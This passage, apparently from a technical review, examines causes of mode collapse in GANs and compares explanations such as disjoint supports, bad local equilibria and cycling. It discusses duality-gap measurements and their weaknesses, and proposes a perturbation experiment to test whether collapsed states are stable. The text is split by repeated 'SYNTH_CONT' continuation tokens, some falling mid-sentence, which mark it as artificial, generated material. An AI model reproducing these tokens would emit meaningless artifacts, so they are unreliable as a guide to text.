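The two predictions are easy to tell apart when half of the modes are missing, but they converge as r goes to 0, where the JSD is about log 2 − ½r(1 + log(1/r)). A network trained on a finite sample can't reliably distinguish an output of 0.001 from 0. On Stacked MNIST, the discriminator would have to learn the right score from the roughly 26 images in a mode. This test therefore cannot separate disjoint supports from mode dropping in a severely collapsed run.

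The scores of real samples could still distinguish the explanations. D* depends only on where a sample lies, so a real digit from a covered mode also scores r/(1 + r). If the generated digits merely lie beside the real ones, the real digit scores 1. At r = 1/1,000 the two scores are about 0.001 and 1, so this test works best where the other one fails. It also checks the explanation of Che and colleagues, who expected real data in covered and missing modes to score alike. The test requires labelled modes and a generator that matches the covered mode's shape.

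When modes are not labelled, *CADMA* can estimate r without the GAN's discriminator. It takes equal numbers of real and generated samples and pairs real samples with generated ones in their neighbourhoods, using each sample at most once. The coverage score is the largest share of samples that can be paired this way. For the ideal collapsed generator, the score equals r because real samples in missing modes stay unpaired. In one test, samples moved gradually from six of seven Gaussian clusters into the remaining one, so the correct score fell from 1 to 1/7. The score's average error was 0.019, compared with 0.206 for the usual recall. An experimenter could check whether a discriminator's output matches r/(1 + r) for this estimate of r.

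### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below follow from the theories described earlier, under the ideal conditions each theory assumes. The gradient is an average over many batches, because a single batch gives a noisy gradient even where the true gradient is zero.

| Explanation | Discriminator output on generated samples | Average generator gradient | Covered modes over time | After a small disturbance |
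|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | 0 | Near zero (minimax) or erratic (non-saturating) | Fixed or wandering | No return |
| Reverse KL | r/(1 + r) | Near zero | Fixed | Return |
| Bad local equilibrium | r/(1 + r) | Near zero | Fixed | Return |
| Cycling | Changes with the covered modes | Large, with a changing direction | Keep changing | More cycling |
| Weak discriminator | About ½ | Near zero | Fixed or drifting slowly | No return |
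| Connected generator | r/(1 + r) in modes, 0 in gaps | Near zero | Fixed | Return |

Watching a run can identify cycling, disjoint supports or a weak discriminator, but it barely distinguishes reverse KL, a bad local equilibrium and a connected generator, because in all three cases the discriminator has adjusted and the generator has stopped changing. In the example of two distant clusters, any split of the samples between the clusters can be an equilibrium. A return to equilibrium should therefore restore the shape of the covered modes and bring back samples that strayed into the gap, but it need not restore the exact proportions.

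The next table gives the expected change in the number of covered modes when the experimenter changes one part of the training.

| Explanation | More discriminator steps | Input noise | Paired loss | Larger discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | Fewer modes | More modes | Little change | No change or fewer modes |
| Reverse KL | Little change | Little change | Possibly more modes | Little change |
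| Bad local equilibrium | Little change | Little change | More modes | Little change |
| Cycling | Faster cycles, which end only near the optimum | More modes | Little change | Unclear |
| Weak discriminator | Little change | Little change | Little change | More variety |
| Connected generator | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |

The test adds input noise to both real and generated samples, and the noise needs to be narrow enough to keep the modes separate. On the ring of eight Gaussians, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would make nearby supports overlap but leave neighbouring modes about 15 standard deviations apart. Noise wide enough to merge the modes would also remove the barrier around a bad local equilibrium, so recovery of the missing modes would no longer be evidence that disjoint supports caused the collapse.

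If the missing modes return under the paired loss, the bad-equilibrium explanation fits best, but the paired loss also penalises missing modes more heavily. Starting from a generator that already covers every mode would separate the two effects. An experimenter could produce one by fixing a set of noise vectors, assigning each to a real sample and training the generator to reproduce those pairs. If the loss favours dropping modes that the generator can cover only by also producing unrealistic samples, as in the reverse-KL and connected-generator explanations, adversarial training should lose those modes again. If the generator collapsed earlier because it was stuck in a bad equilibrium, it should now keep them.

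The connected-generator explanation predicts no response to any of these four changes, so it needs its own test. The experimenter could give the generator a random label from 1 to 8 along with the noise, so that it can send each label to a different cluster without stretching its output across a gap.

### Measuring whether either network can still gain

Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed measuring how much the networks could still gain by changing alone. Their measure is the duality gap, a quantity from game theory:

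DG(G, D) = max over D′ of M(G, D′) − min over G′ of M(G′, D)

Here M is half the value function V. The first term is the best result any discriminator could get against the current generator, and the second is the best result any generator could get against the current discriminator. The gap is zero at a Nash equilibrium. With unrestricted networks, it is never smaller than the JSD. A generator that reproduces half the modes therefore has a gap of at least 0.216, and one that draws only one MNIST digit, but perfectly, has a gap of at least 0.53.

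Nobody can compute the two best replies exactly, so Grnarova and colleagues approximated them by training a copy of each network for a fixed number of steps against its frozen opponent. When a generator alternated between the modes of a Gaussian mixture, the gap was large and oscillated. When an MNIST generator stayed on a single digit, the gap was flat but above zero. The way the gap changes during training can therefore distinguish a generator that cycles between modes from one that stays collapsed.

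They also used the first term alone to score generators, and they report −1.07 for a residual non-saturating GAN on CIFAR-10. Judging by its size, this score is on the scale of V, where a perfect generator scores −1.39. The difference corresponds to a JSD of about 0.16, the same as for a generator that perfectly covers about 60% of equally likely modes. But a generator that covers every mode with flawed images can have the same score, so the score doesn't measure how many modes a generator covers.

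Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, found a weakness in the duality gap estimate. Each network copy trained to estimate the gap starts from the current weights, so it never moves if the gradient there is zero. The estimated gap is then zero whether the networks are at a good equilibrium, a bad local equilibrium or a saddle point. Collapsed runs on Gaussian mixtures did produce estimates close to zero. When Sidheekh and colleagues added random noise to each copy's weights before training it, the estimate stayed near zero for runs that had learned the data but rose to a positive value for the collapsed ones. They concluded that the collapsed networks were at stationary points that were not Nash equilibria.

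This is direct evidence against Kodali and colleagues' version of the hypothesis, because at a local equilibrium a small change to one network should not improve that network's loss. It is compatible with the revised hypothesis that the collapsed networks are at a stable stationary point.

The main reason for doubt is the size of the disturbance. Sidheekh and colleagues suggest noise about as large as the standard deviation of the network's weights, which is large enough that it could carry a generator over a barrier. However, they tried different sizes, with 50 trials per setting, and even small disturbances raised the gap in collapsed runs. Another reason for doubt is that they caused the collapse deliberately, by changing the learning rates and the order of updates, so their runs may not represent collapse in general.

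The gap is the sum of the two networks' gains, and reporting each gain separately would be more informative. If only the discriminator can gain, it has not caught up with the generator. If only the generator can gain, it is at a saddle point of its loss, like the working GANs that Berard and colleagues measured, so this alone is not a sign of collapse.

This method cannot show whether training would return the disturbed networks to their earlier state, because it keeps the opponent frozen. Testing that requires training both networks again.

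### Three confounds

The discriminator used in training and a freshly trained one can score the same samples differently. The generator learns from the first, which was also trained against earlier generators and may lag behind the current one. A fresh discriminator shows what a network of that kind could learn. But if its output is near 0 on generated samples, that is weak evidence that disjoint supports caused a collapse, because Arjovsky and Bottou's fresh discriminators also classified good generators' samples as fake.

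As a compromise, Grnarova and colleagues started from the current discriminator's weights, trained it further on data the GAN had not seen, and computed the scores on a third set. They needed separate sets because a discriminator that memorises its real examples scores generated samples near 0 for that reason alone. Huang and colleagues cite work in which the discriminator's slopes at real and generated samples grow further apart as it starts to overfit. Tracking this gap takes less computation and can warn of memorisation.

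Comparing the discriminator before and after further training helps show whether the networks have settled. If its output is already r/(1 + r) and further training does not change it, the discriminator has caught up with the generator, as it should at a resting point. If further training changes the output a lot, the networks are probably still changing.

Measuring the discriminator alone reveals little about the variety of the generator's samples. *UCD* tests classification with the discriminator that the generator trains against. Its best variant raised top-three accuracy on ImageNet from about 10% to 40%, but the generator's recall, which measures variety, rose only from 0.56 to 0.58.

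The assumption that the generator matches the shape of the modes it covers also fails for real images. Suppose the generator reaches only a share s of the probability in each mode it covers and samples that part in the right proportions. The optimal discriminator's output is then rs/(1 + rs). A generator that reaches an eighth of each of the eight modes gives 1/9, the same value as one that reproduces a single mode perfectly. The bunched samples that Lin and colleagues found suggest that such cases are realistic.

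The error grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Suppose a mode is a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, and the generator's version is 10% too narrow. At a typical generated sample, the logarithm of p_data/p_gen falls by about 0.0104 per dimension, so the ratio is about 0.35 in 100 dimensions and about 0.00003 in 1,000. In 1,000 dimensions, a generator with this barely visible flaw would get an output near 0, as if the supports were disjoint. The formula is therefore reliable only for low-dimensional data, where the generator can match the modes almost exactly.

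Several causes can act in one run. A generator may overshoot into a collapsed state because of cycling and then stay there because of a barrier. One failure can also hide another. In the Stacked MNIST comparison by Huang and colleagues, the missing modes became visible only after a second gradient penalty stopped training from diverging. A single change, such as a larger discriminator, may affect more than one cause.

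### A decisive experiment

The experiment should start with data whose modes are known and whose shape the generator can match, such as eight Gaussians in the plane, and the generator's input noise should have at least two dimensions. The experimenter trains many GANs from different random starts and saves both networks and the optimiser state whenever a run has missed modes for a long time. The networks should not be too large or too well tuned, because either can hide bad basins, as Sun and colleagues conceded.

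Before classifying these runs, the experimenter should test the measurements on runs where each cause has been introduced deliberately, because measurements that cannot tell those runs apart will not classify the others correctly. Embedding the plane in a higher-dimensional space would make the supports thin. A very small discriminator would be weak, and a strict limit on the generator's slope would exaggerate the effect of connectedness. Starting with a generator that covers half of the modes and a discriminator trained to its optimum would place training at the suspected bad equilibrium.

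Each saved run then continues unchanged for a while. The experimenter records which modes it covers, how both discriminators score real and generated samples in each mode, and the average gradient. These measurements already distinguish runs that cycle from runs that have stopped.

To test whether the collapsed state is stable, the experimenter makes two copies of a saved run and adds small random changes to both networks in one of them. Both copies then train on the same real samples and noise vectors, so any difference between them comes from those changes. The experimenter should compare the generated samples, because different weights can produce the same output. The collapsed state is stable if the gap between the two sets of samples closes and unstable if it keeps growing.

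The copies need long training runs because a disturbance along an unstable direction may grow slowly. In the Dirac-GAN with a learning rate of 0.1, a disturbance takes about 3,700 steps to grow a hundredfold. The test also needs disturbances of several sizes, because a large one tests how wide the basin is, not whether the resting point is stable.

Repeating the disturbance with one network frozen at a time would separate the two versions of the hypothesis. If neither network can lower its loss by moving alone, the collapsed run is at a local equilibrium. If training also brings the pair back after a joint disturbance, that point is stable. If the generator can lower its loss alone but the pair still returns, the run is at a stable stationary point that is not a local equilibrium.

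Finally, the experimenter restarts every saved run with one change at a time: more discriminator steps, input noise, a paired loss or a larger discriminator. A new loss or discriminator should first train against the frozen generator, because an unprepared discriminator would itself greatly disturb the run. The control run needs the same preparation with the original loss and network. With 20 saved runs, five conditions including the control, and five random seeds, this takes 500 short runs, which need little compute for two-dimensional data. If two changes each help some of the runs, combining them would be worthwhile.

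If most of the stopped runs return after a disturbance and recover their modes only under the paired loss, that would strongly favour a trap created by the loss. Recovery with narrow input noise would favour disjoint supports, and a steady change of modes would favour cycling. The results could easily differ from run to run, which would suggest that mode collapse has no single cause. One could then repeat the same steps on Stacked MNIST, where the modes are still countable but the equal-shape formula is less reliable.

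### Which parts researchers have already done

Researchers have done most of the steps, but on different GANs. Arjovsky and Bottou trained fresh discriminators but did not count modes. Sun and colleagues checked the predicted outputs in their two-cluster run. They also restarted training from a good generator and a collapsed run's discriminator, which is close to the test that starts with every mode covered. Huang and colleagues changed only the loss, but trained each network from scratch instead of restarting a collapsed one.

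The stability of collapsed states has received less attention. The eigenvalue studies of deep GANs did not settle it, and the clearer results come from simpler models, such as Bond and Doğan's linear GAN and the flows of Brandon and colleagues.

Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2025), in *Limited Memory LRSGA Optimizer to Competitive Optimization*, estimated stability from an ordinary training run, without disturbing it. They recorded the weights of an MNIST GAN at regular intervals, compressed each record to 40 numbers, and fitted the matrix that best maps each compressed record to the next. If the largest eigenvalue of this matrix exceeds 1 in absolute value, small differences grow. This value was 2.81 for the widely used optimiser Adam, though at 150 times its best learning rate, and about 1.12 and 1.14 for their own two optimisers. They call the latter results nearly marginal stability, but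 both exceed 1 by more than their own tolerance of 0.05.

The method is attractive because it needs only saved weights, but it would not yet identify a collapsed equilibrium. As described, the fit has no constant term, so networks at rest with nonzero weights give an eigenvalue of 1 whether or not the equilibrium is stable. Subtracting the resting weights first would fix this. The proposed indicator of mode collapse tracks the variance of the generator's weights over time and does not use its images. A generator that has settled on one mode has constant weights, so the indicator would not detect the collapse.

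None of these studies disturbed both networks of a collapsed GAN and then resumed training both, which would show whether the collapsed state is stable.
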